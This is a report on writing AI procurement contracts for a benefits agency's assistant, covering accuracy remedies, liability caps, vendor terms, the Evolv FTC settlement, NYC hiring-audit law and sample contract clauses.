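The threshold for a remedy needs as much care as a pass mark. ThoughtRiver's compromise on accuracy lets the customer request a repair if performance falls materially below the benchmark, for example by more than 10%. If the vendor hasn't repaired it within 30 days, the customer can end the affected part of the service for a refund. With a benchmark of 95%, a 10% fall could mean a drop to 85% (ten percentage points) or to 85.5% (a tenth of 95). On either reading, the error rate would have to almost triple before the customer could request a repair.

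Shelkey (2026), in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, observes that customers often neglect the terms for changing vendors until they want to change. These terms should cover continued access during the move, the return or deletion of data, and the extraction of custom settings. For the assistant, the valuable material includes the test questions, the marking guide and the copy of the rulebook that the vendor split up for searching. The vendor may want to keep its general instructions, but it has little reason to withhold the parts of them that restate the agency's rules.

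### What a 10% credit covers

Suppose the agency pays $50,000 a month and gets a 10% service credit, or $5,000, in any month when accuracy falls below the agreed level. The assistant answers 100,000 questions a month. Reopening a case and contacting the claimant takes a caseworker 20 minutes, which costs $15 at $45 an hour.

| Fall in accuracy | Extra wrong answers a month | Cost of correcting them | Credit | Cost left with the agency |
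| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 points | 300 | $4,500 | $5,000 | None |
| 1 point | 1,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 3 points, from 97% to 94% | 3,000 | $45,000 | $5,000 | $40,000 |

The agency could only estimate the fall in accuracy from samples. If caseworkers find 24 errors in 400 answers, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 9%. Correcting the errors above a 3% baseline would then cost between about $16,000 and $87,000 a month, and even the low figure is three times the credit.

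These costs apply only if the agency already knows which answers were wrong. Reading all 100,000 at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours, so the agency would instead search the logs for the affected topics and miss some claimants.

A vendor would object to paying the full $45,000, which is 90% of its revenue for the month, and would raise its price to cover the risk. The parties could instead agree on a credit of $15 for each estimated extra error, up to half the monthly fee. The agency would get $25,000 in this example, and the vendor would have a much stronger reason to repair the assistant quickly. The formula matters because an alarm under Schedule 5 is not a breach, so the agency can't claim damages for the fall itself and gets only what the contract provides.

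### Terms that can cancel a testing duty

If the assistant then fails a formal retest, the vendor has broken its promise of a result, but the vendor's standard terms may still leave the agency with almost no remedy.

An "as is" disclaimer lets the vendor argue that it never promised accuracy, so the testing schedule has to override it. An exclusive-remedy term can do more damage because it limits what the buyer can recover even when the vendor has failed. If the $5,000 credit is the agency's "sole and exclusive remedy", a three-point fall lasting a year would cost the agency $540,000 to correct, and the agency would recover $60,000.

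Under US sales law, a court can set aside an exclusive remedy that fails of its essential purpose, for example when a seller promises only to repair a product and never succeeds in repairing it. But that law may not apply to the assistant, which is probably a service. Anthropic and OpenAI also provide in their contracts that their liability limits still apply if a remedy fails in this way.

Most vendors exclude "indirect" or "consequential" losses as well. A vendor could argue that staff time spent correcting answers is indirect, so the contract should list it as a direct loss. Anthropic's exclusion also covers the cost of buying a substitute.

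A liability cap sets the most the vendor will pay in total. If the cap equals the fees paid in the previous 12 months, the agency could recover up to $600,000 after a full year but only $100,000 after two monthly payments, when the system is new and may be most likely to fail. If a planted false deadline reached all 2,000 claimants who ask in one month, and correcting each case cost $400, the total would be $800,000, which exceeds even the full-year cap.

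Vendors have good reason to want some cap on liability, since no company can price an unlimited risk on a $600,000 contract. National Law Review suggests a multiple of the fees, with a higher "supercap" for certain harms. The agency could ask for one that covers the cost of correcting wrong answers, and base it on the fees payable for the first year so that a failure early in the contract doesn't reduce it.

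### What vendors' standard terms offer

Two large model providers promise very little in their standard terms about the accuracy of outputs. Anthropic provides its services and outputs "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are accurate. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement warrants that its services will materially conform to their documentation, but makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating whether outputs are accurate. A model can conform to its documentation and still get an appeal deadline wrong. Both companies cap their liability at 12 months' fees, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* finds the same cap in a later version of OpenAI's agreement.

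A vendor's service terms may override the main agreement a customer has negotiated. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, prevail over a customer's agreement if the two conflict. The terms also make customers responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on their behalf.

Some coding tools' terms make the customer pay for the company's losses. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) quotes clauses that require customers of Replit, Cursor and JetBrains to cover claims arising from their use of the tools or the content they submit. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) studied the consumer terms of six AI services as of November 2025. None assured users of accuracy, performance or stability, and all reserved the right to change the service without notice.

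For contracts more generally, the best-known figures come from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, published through Stanford's CodeX centre, reports that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, compared with 81% of ordinary online software vendors. Only 17% of the AI contracts warranted that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of the software contracts, so an agency whose vendor refuses this warranty is in a common position.

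The sample limits how far these percentages can be generalised. Mack describes it as "a sampling of contracts from various AI vendors" without giving its size or explaining how TermScout chose it. It is also unclear how many of the contracts were vendors' opening forms and how many were signed deals. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) separately analysed 880 vendor forms and 289 negotiated agreements from TermScout, and treated only the negotiated agreements as evidence of what the market accepts. According to TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist*, the company leaves AI-specific clauses out of its favourability scores because market norms are still forming.

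Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) draws on 16,140 signed agreements from 2,223 companies. In the year to June 2026, 96% of its cloud service agreements capped liability at one times the fees, and only 26% included a service level agreement, which typically covers uptime and response time. One in five had a negotiated AI-specific edit, up from under 4% in 2024. Some of those edits made the customer solely responsible for the accuracy of outputs. Supercaps, which are higher liability caps for specific claims, appeared in 6.9% of agreements. By default they cover confidentiality, security and indemnities, so a supercap for failed accuracy tests would be unusual.

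All of these agreements started from Common Paper's templates, and the total includes confidentiality agreements. They show what companies change in a ready-made contract, but may be a poor guide to a large public purchase in which each side has its own lawyers.

Buyers of important systems are getting somewhat better terms, according to Shelkey, who leads the technology contracts practice at Morgan Lewis. More deals now include accuracy thresholds and duties to repair poor output, though vendors still resist. This is one lawyer's experience and comes without figures, but it suggests that an agency with a large contract can get more than the standard terms. The Open Contracting Partnership warns public buyers, however, that unrealistic accuracy demands can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail.

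### The Evolv settlement

Some US schools got out of their contracts only because a regulator stepped in. Evolv Technologies, which sells scanners that use AI to look for weapons, generally signed schools to multi-year contracts. In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. After officials raised the sensitivity, the system had a 50% false alarm rate, according to the complaint.

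The contracts gave schools no right to cancel. Holyoak (2024) pointed out in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that a school that left early could have owed every remaining payment.

The settlement, set out in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), gave certain schools 60 days to cancel their contracts and owe nothing for later months. A court entered the order on 5 December 2024, about 26 months after the stabbing. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, the company said the FTC had challenged its past marketing, not the core efficacy of its products.

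The exit was open only to schools that had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded those that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. Schools in those groups probably had a better chance to see how the product performed, but a buyer that tests carefully could lose this kind of relief. Baltimore's schools signed too late to qualify, agreeing to a four-year, $5.46 million deal in 2024 while the FTC was still investigating, as Government Technology reported.

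Evolv (2025) announced that only five of the 65 eligible customers had cancelled, and presented this as a sign of confidence in the scanners. The customers may have stayed for that reason, but schools may also have stayed because replacing a security system is disruptive. All five that cancelled asked to keep their scanners until the end of the school year.

A future regulator may not provide even this much. Holyoak supported the case but argued that the FTC had no power under the statute it used to rewrite contracts. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the order, including the right to cancel. A buyer can avoid relying on the outcome of that argument by writing its own exit:

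> 20.1 Late work. If the Vendor misses a deadline for a test, report or record, it shall explain the delay within two working days. That month's fee falls by 1% for each working day of delay, up to 10%.
>
> 20.2 Repair. After a failed test or an alarm, the Vendor shall repair the Assistant within 20 working days, unless a Schedule sets another deadline. Meanwhile, the Vendor shall, if asked, return to the last accepted configuration, with the current rulebook, provided that version is available and has no known Critical or Serious weakness. A repair period does not delay any duty to switch off answers.
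>
> 20.3 Price. The Agency shall not pay for topics that the Vendor has switched off after a failure. After an alarm under paragraph 4(c) of Schedule 5, the Vendor shall credit $15 for each estimated extra wrong answer, up to half the monthly fee, each month until the error rate returns to the baseline. The estimate is the rise in the error rate multiplied by the number of answers that month.
>
> 20.4 Exit. The Agency may end the contract, or remove the affected topics, if a repair is late or fails its retest, or if the same fault occurs three times in 12 months. The Vendor shall refund prepaid fees for the remaining period and all fees for the affected topics since the failure.
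>
> 20.5 Moving. When the contract ends for any reason, the Vendor shall, if asked, run the Assistant for up to six more months at the current fee. Within ten working days of a request, it shall hand over the test records, the logs, the divided rulebook and the instructions that restate the Agency's rules.
>
> 20.6 Liability. These remedies do not replace damages for breach. The reasonable costs of finding and correcting wrong answers, and of staff who replace the Assistant, are direct losses. The Vendor's total liability for them is limited to twice the fees payable for the first 12 months, whenever the failure occurs.
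>
> 20.7 Agency's fault. Paragraphs 20.3 and 20.4 do not apply to the extent that the Vendor's records show that the Agency's data or failure to give notice caused the problem.

### Why an upstream provider may refuse

A flow-down clause requires the vendor to impose the same terms on its suppliers. GSA limits its flow-down duty to suppliers that handle government data. A private or local buyer might ask to apply the whole testing schedule to the upstream provider, but the provider will probably refuse.

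The model provider's reasons are understandable. It sells one model to many customers and can't keep a version unchanged for each of them. It doesn't control the vendor's instructions or search step, and it may never learn that the model is being used to explain benefits law. The fees are also too small for any provider to accept the vendor's exposure. At the token prices used earlier for the regression suite, 100,000 answers a month cost about $15,000 a year in model fees, while the vendor could owe the agency $1.2 million under Clause 20.

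The vendor is left between two contracts that don't match. The OpenAI entries below come from its May 2025 agreement.

| What the agency wants | The provider's standard term | Consequence for the vendor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pass mark | Anthropic gives no accuracy warranty | It must promise the result on its own account |
| 60 days to test a new model | Anthropic can end the whole agreement on 30 days' notice | Its promise may depend on having another model ready |
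| Time to assess a harmful update | OpenAI gives customers five business days after notice of materially reduced functionality to decide whether to leave | It must decide before caseworkers can finish a full test |
| Compensation for wrong answers | Both exclude indirect losses and cap the rest | It can recover little or nothing upstream |

Providers also impose obligations on vendors. Anthropic requires its customers to tell users not to rely on factual statements in outputs without checking them independently. The vendor must therefore give claimants this warning, and might later cite it to argue that nobody was at fault for a wrong deadline. The contract should state that a warning to claimants does not change any pass mark.

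The warning may not protect the agency either. ThoughtRiver suggests citing a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. In the benefits example, the agency is in the airline's position. The decision might help a claimant against the agency, but it doesn't oblige the vendor to reimburse the agency.

### What remains after a refusal

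The vendor can at least disclose the upstream terms. It should attach them to the contract and list each conflict with the testing schedule. It should also report changes, since Anthropic can amend its terms on 30 days' notice. Disclosure won't fix a conflict, but it lets the agency account for the conflict in the price or choose another vendor.

The vendor can also do the testing that the provider won't, as it already does with the weekly regression suite.

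A second supplier gives the agency an alternative if the first model fails or becomes unavailable. The backup has to pass the tests too, which could double the marking. The agency might use the backup only for questions about appeal deadlines, where two caseworkers can mark the 560 test questions in 56 hours. A backup model won't help if the vendor's own search step retrieves the wrong page, because both models would receive that page.

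National Law Review argues that the vendor should carry any remaining risk, because the vendor chose the supplier and is best placed to check the supplier's work. Vendors answer that they can't control a model they only rent. But they choose which model to rent, how to test it and how fast to switch it off, so it is fair for them to bear a capped share of the cost.

The vendor's promise protects the agency only up to the amount the vendor can pay. Honigman's *AI insurance gap* reports that insurers increasingly limited or excluded AI-related losses in 2025 and 2026. The agency should ask for the policy's exclusions as well as the insurance certificate, because a small vendor without cover could not pay $1.2 million even if the contract required it.

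### Sending a disputed result to an expert

Suppose the assistant may make at most seven serious errors on the 500 general questions, and the caseworkers count eight. The vendor disputes two of them, and if either mark changes, the assistant passes. A lawsuit would be very slow, so the parties can agree instead to let an independent expert decide.

In expert determination, a specialist answers a defined question using their own knowledge and the records, and the parties agree to be bound by the answer. An arbitrator works more like a private judge, hearing each side's case and often ruling on the whole dispute. The contract should state whether it is appointing an expert or an arbitrator, because courts may review and enforce their decisions under different rules. A public agency should also check that it has the power to accept a binding decision.

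The expert's field should match the dispute. A former benefits adjudicator can decide whether an answer would have made a claimant miss a deadline, while a statistician can decide whether the vendor drew a sample at random. Neither should decide what the contract means or how much the vendor owes in damages. To reduce bias, the adjudicator can mark the disputed answers without knowing which side disputes them or how many errors the pass mark allows.

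When the marking guide does not cover a question, the expert should remove the question and the agency should replace it with one from its reserve set. Otherwise the expert would be making up a rule after the test, and that one rule could decide whether the agency has to pay.

> 21.1 Within five working days of receiving the result, either party may refer a dispute about a mark, a sample, a calculation or the cause of a failure to the expert named in the order form for that subject.
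>
> 21.2 The expert acts as an expert and not as an arbitrator, and shall give written reasons within ten working days. The decision binds both parties except for fraud or obvious error. Courts decide all other disputes.
>
> 21.3 Answers that the Vendor has switched off stay off until the expert decides. If the expert finds that the Assistant passed, the Agency shall pay the fees it withheld for that period.
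>
> 21.4 The parties shall share the expert's fee in proportion to the number of disputed points each loses.

The provider hasn't agreed to this process, so the expert's decision doesn't bind it. To recover its losses from Anthropic, the vendor must first try to settle informally for 45 days and then go to arbitration, in San Francisco or Dublin depending on where the vendor is based. The vendor should not be able to delay the agency's refund until the arbitration ends.

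## Where framework-based obligations fall short

The benefits agency's six schedules depend on caseworkers who can mark answers, lawyers who can negotiate, and a vendor willing to accept a pass mark. Many buyers have much less, perhaps only the vendor's promise to follow a framework and a certificate to support it.

### Good procedures, bad answers

A vendor can follow a framework carefully and still supply an assistant that gives claimants the wrong deadline. Suppose the vendor lists wrong deadlines as a risk, tests for them and finds an error rate of 6%. A manager accepts that rate in writing and reviews the decision every quarter. The vendor has done something under all four functions of NIST's voluntary framework, but the framework sets no maximum error rate, and 6% of claimants who ask about deadlines still get a wrong one.

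An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same gap. An auditor from a certification body reads the company's policies and procedures, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow them. The company must correct serious departures before it gets the certificate, which normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year. For the benefits assistant, the auditor would check that the vendor had set criteria for releasing a product, run the tests and acted on the results. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so if the vendor's own criterion allowed 10% of answers to be wrong, an assistant with a 6% error rate would meet it. The auditor might object if that criterion contradicted the vendor's risk assessment.

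A buyer should ask for the certificate's scope statement and statement of applicability, which are more informative than the certificate itself. The scope statement identifies the parts of the business that the auditor examined, which may not include the team that built the assistant. The statement of applicability lists the controls the company uses and its reasons for leaving out others. A buyer should not accept the upstream provider's certificate as evidence about the vendor.

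Test scores can't fully replace process evidence, because an acceptance test measures one configuration in one month. If an engineer rewords the standing instructions the following month, the vendor's procedures determine whether anyone there notices. If two vendors have the same score, the agency should prefer the one with better procedures.

### When a company decides whether the duty applies

A compulsory duty doesn't help much if the company bound by it can decide that it doesn't apply. New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented example. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and can seek up to $1,500 per violation per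 day. Its implementing rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), took effect on 5 July 2023.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the rule, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool meets this definition, so an employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight could consider itself exempt, while another employer using the same tool is covered.

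For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Where they found no report, the employer may have broken the law, but it may also have used no tool covered by the law, decided that its tool was exempt, or posted the report somewhere obscure. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer owed one. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample was largely companies that recruit Cornell students, so the rates may differ in other parts of the job market.

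The published reports were mostly favourable. They give each group's impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects that group divided by the highest rate for any group. If 50% of men and 40% of women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8, the level below which US agencies generally suspect discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, but publishing a low one could lead to a lawsuit under other laws. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published results may therefore be favourable because employers with poor results withheld them.

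Even a published audit may not show whether a tool is biased. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined the 116 audits they could find by early November 2024 and found that missing demographic data was a major weakness. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, so the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.84. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and ten of them advance. If all 40 are women, the true ratio is 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools with acceptable published ratios could fall below 0.8 once they allowed for missing data.

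Pooling data can also hide bias. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for an example that appears to merge results from different jobs and different employers. The invented figures below show how two skewed results can combine into a perfect one.

| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Lowest impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
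| Employer B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

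The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It agreed to route complaints properly and consult the city's technology office, but declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Relying on complaints suits this law badly because rejected applicants seldom know that a tool was involved.

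Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires more research, but only on how such tools affect the city's own employees. More investigators could uncover employers who wrongly claim an exemption, but a narrow definition would still exempt many others.

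The law did put some audits on the public record, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs in order to comply. A contract can do better because it can name the system it covers, so the vendor of the benefits assistant can't argue that the assistant is exempt. Some discretion remains in terms such as GSA's, under which the vendor decides whether a change is material. The agency can limit it by requiring an answer either way:

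> If the Vendor decides that a change does not require a test, it shall tell the Agency by the date the test would have been due, describe the change and give its reasons. If it sends neither a test result nor this statement by that date, it is in breach.

With this clause, silence from the vendor no longer leaves the agency guessing.

### Purchases that nobody negotiates

A testing clause has no effect on a purchase that nobody negotiates. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They concluded that cities most often acquire AI without holding a formal competition to publish their requirements and compare bids.

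Cities can acquire AI without going through that process. Staff can often buy a cheap subscription with a government purchasing card, or use a free tool, without telling the technology department. Companies and universities donate systems. A city can "piggyback" on another government's contract, usually without reopening its terms. A vendor may also add AI features to software that the city bought years earlier, as several interviewees found when they tried to switch those features off.

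Even when negotiation took place, it often failed. Vendors refused to disclose basic performance figures or accuracy for different demographic groups, often claiming that the information was proprietary. One team bought a chatbot without discussing wrong answers with the vendor. One city discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls. Several employees regretted their contract terms only after they had signed and the system had caused harm.

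The interviews also include successes. One city had made an AI review compulsory, and its IT director turned down a vendor that called its performance data proprietary. The director's power to refuse the purchase mattered more than the quality of the contract template. Another vendor disclosed the limits of its autonomous drones, which helped the city avoid using them where they were inaccurate.

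Nineteen interviews can show that these routes exist and how they work, but not what share of purchases they account for. Johnson and colleagues found participants through professional contacts and acknowledge that the sample leans towards large cities. Small towns probably have less bargaining power than these cities, so the findings may understate their difficulties. The study also included no interviews with vendors, who might have explained their refusals differently.

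State contracts provide broader but less detailed evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. It classified 77% of their provisions as boilerplate and found that only 2.4% addressed fairness and accountability. The second figure is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems, because one strong testing clause would make up only 2.5% of a 40-clause contract. The analysis is more persuasive on shared contracts, which save each government the cost of negotiating but can commit many of them to the same weak terms for years.

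Small buyers therefore need a check that applies when someone starts to use a tool, whatever it cost. Three of the seven cities had set up an AI review outside formal procurement, and such a review can cover free and donated tools. A town that can't change a vendor's terms can still test the product. If two employees each spend three minutes marking every answer, 100 answers take ten hours of combined staff time. Finding no serious errors would suggest that the rate of serious errors is below about 3%. If the product fails, the town can choose not to use it for questions about deadlines. Before the next renewal, towns that share a contract can also ask the government that negotiates it to include a testing schedule.

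### People outside the contract

Even a well-negotiated contract may give no rights to the people the system affects. A claimant who misses an appeal because of an agency's AI assistant hasn't signed the agency's contract with the vendor and usually can't sue the vendor for breaching it. US law lets an outsider enforce a contract if the parties intended it to benefit that outsider, but courts are reluctant to find that intention in government contracts. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let a county sue drug companies for overcharging its clinics in breach of pricing agreements with the federal government. The agreements repeated duties from a statute that gave the clinics no right to sue. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 allows a contract to give outsiders enforceable rights, but commercial contracts routinely exclude those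 rights.

The parties can also give up the protection. If the agency's director has announced a launch date and the assistant narrowly fails its test, the agency can waive the pass mark, and claimants may never know there was one.

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who welcomed the softer wording of GSA's final clause, sees a wider problem in what she calls "regulation by contract". *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) argues that agreements between the US government and individual companies are replacing public rules on military AI. Such agreements bind only those who sign them and are made without public debate. Her main example is OpenAI's February 2026 deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI amended the deal's terms on domestic surveillance within days, after a public backlash. The Pentagon had just designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to drop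 its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Tillipman also doubts that contracts can stop a harmful use in time. During a dispute, a federal contractor typically has to keep working and seek money later, and ending the contract doesn't undo what has already happened. She thinks technical controls may prevent a use that contract terms can't, if the customer tolerates them.

In her example, unlike the benefits agency's purchase, the vendor was trying to restrain a government with unusual powers. An agency that can switch off the assistant doesn't have to wait for a court. But her points about who is bound and how quietly the terms can change apply to both. Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, reaches a similar conclusion about public buyers in general. He argues that relying on industry-led standards weakens them, as does the vendor's advantage in setting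 benchmarks and assessing itself, and he proposes an independent authority instead. A Jotwell review of his work adds that Britain has used procurement for other social goals, such as protecting the environment, with mixed results.

The case for using procurement rests largely on speed and reach. The Federation of American Scientists argues that contract language can bring concrete benefits without new AI legislation, which is hard to pass. *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, a Tech Policy Press article by members of the city study's research team, calls procurement one of the few levers governments have while there is no federal regulation of AI vendors. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes governments in California using procurement to get more transparency from vendors. A buyer can also write far more specific requirements than a legislature, which is unlikely to set an error rate for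 one agency's appeal deadlines.

However, a procurement contract can be given too many purposes. A Lawfare article criticized GSA's draft clause as "too many competing agendas forced into a single instrument". Procurement is a reasonable way to set a standard for a particular product but a poor way to decide what protection everyone should have, because it doesn't protect people whose agency bought badly or whose private landlord uses the same model.

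An agency can reduce the problem for its own claimants by publishing each test result and each waiver, with reasons, so that granting a waiver at least carries political risk. It can also accept late appeals from people who relied on a wrong answer, if the law allows. Late appeals would help claimants more than a right to sue the vendor, since most couldn't afford a lawsuit over one payment. The agency can then recover its own costs under Clause 20.

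### Statutes that reward following a framework

Legislation can protect people who have no contract, and some statutes give companies a legal advantage for following a framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, mainly prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as unlawful discrimination or self-harm. The state attorney general enforces it, and individuals can't sue under it.

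The statute gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through feedback, testing such as red-teaming, or following state agencies' guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The statute refers to the most recent version of the profile, so what counts as compliance can change when NIST revises it.

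This design gives companies a reason to test, since a company that never looks for violations can't claim to have discovered any. The internal-review route is more likely to encourage paperwork. NIST's documents have no compulsory steps, which makes "substantial" compliance hard to define. A company preparing for a dispute may find it cheaper to write a policy for each outcome than to run a thousand test questions. The statute has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to judge which effect is stronger.

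Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as first passed, gave a company a defence if it both discovered and cured a violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with NIST's framework or a comparable one. Requiring a cure is an improvement, because a company gets no defence for finding a fault and leaving it in place. But Colorado postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026, and lawmakers then took up a narrower replacement. A company that adopted a framework only to qualify for the 2024 defence may no longer have it, and any company should check the current statute before relying on it.

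These defences matter less to the benefits agency than a vendor might suggest. A vendor whose assistant gives a wrong deadline by mistake probably doesn't violate the Texas act, because nobody intended the harm. A defence against the attorney general also doesn't excuse a vendor that misses a pass mark it agreed to in a contract. The agency can prevent the vendor from arguing otherwise by adding one sentence to the contract: "A defence under any statute does not reduce the Vendor's duties under this contract."

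### Actions that nobody thought to test

A test covers only the uses that its writers foresaw. This limit is manageable for an assistant that only answers questions, because claimants' past questions are a fair guide to their future ones. It becomes more serious if the agency lets the assistant act as an agent that can look up a claimant's record, fill in forms and file appeals.

If such an agent chooses among five actions at each of ten steps, it could follow 5^10 sequences, or almost ten million, and the agency can test only a tiny share of them. Errors can also accumulate. If the agent is right 99% of the time at each of 20 steps, and the errors are independent, it completes the whole task correctly only about 82% of the time (0.99^20). Agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the real figure may be higher, but the agency can't determine it from a score for single steps.

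The agent can also cause harm without making any error that a tester had defined. For example, a claimant might ask it to "sort out" a letter about an overpayment. The agent files an appeal on time and on the right form, but the appeal cancels a repayment plan the claimant had already agreed with a caseworker. A marker reading the transcript could well pass every step. The agency should therefore run such tests on simulated records, then check how the records changed.

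Frameworks ask organisations to think about likely uses and misuses, which helps, but they can't supply what nobody has imagined. It is more effective to limit what the agent can do:

> The Assistant may take only the actions listed in Schedule 1, and only on the record of the claimant who is using it. Before it submits, changes or withdraws anything, it shall show the claimant what it will do and ask for confirmation. The Vendor shall ensure that the Agency can reverse the action for ten working days. Adding an action is a Material Change and requires a full acceptance test and red-team checks. If the Agency discovers a use or harm that the tests do not cover, it may add a test for it, up to four times a year. The Vendor shall suspend the affected action until the Assistant passes the new test.

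The first paragraph matters most because it limits the damage from failures that nobody predicted. Confirmation is a weaker protection because many people will click "yes" without reading. Vendors may object to the last paragraph because they can't price a test that doesn't exist yet, so that paragraph includes a yearly limit. The agency also has to accept an agent that is slower and less useful to claimants who struggle with forms, because it has to stop for approval.

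### What frameworks do achieve

Frameworks still make testing obligations easier to write because they give people from different professions a common vocabulary. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a report on AI regulation by the New York City Public Advocate, uses NIST's definition of risk, which combines the likelihood of an event with the size of its consequences. If the agency's lawyers and the vendor's engineers share this definition, they can see that a rare error that causes someone to lose an appeal may deserve more testing than a common spelling mistake.

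A framework also provides a minimum list of questions, which may be its greatest benefit for a small buyer with no AI specialist. The city team that never discussed wrong answers with its chatbot vendor would have found "confabulation" among the twelve risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile. But the questions are useful only if the buyer can judge the answers. One privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for a statistical measure of performance and then didn't know whether the reported value was good. Several interviewees wanted thresholds, which existing guidance deliberately leaves to each city.

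Shared text should also make negotiations take less time, although the studies here don't measure the saving. Suppose 50 towns each spend 20 hours negotiating their own testing terms, for a total of 1,000 hours. If they instead spent 100 hours drafting a common schedule and four hours each adapting it, the total would be 300. The vendor would save time as well, because its lawyers could review the common text once. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues interviewed planned to adopt only selected parts of the GovAI Coalition's templates, which reduces the saving but lets each city keep terms it cares about. A common schedule can save time and still allow for local terms if it fixes the testing method and lets each town set its own languages, topics and pass marks.
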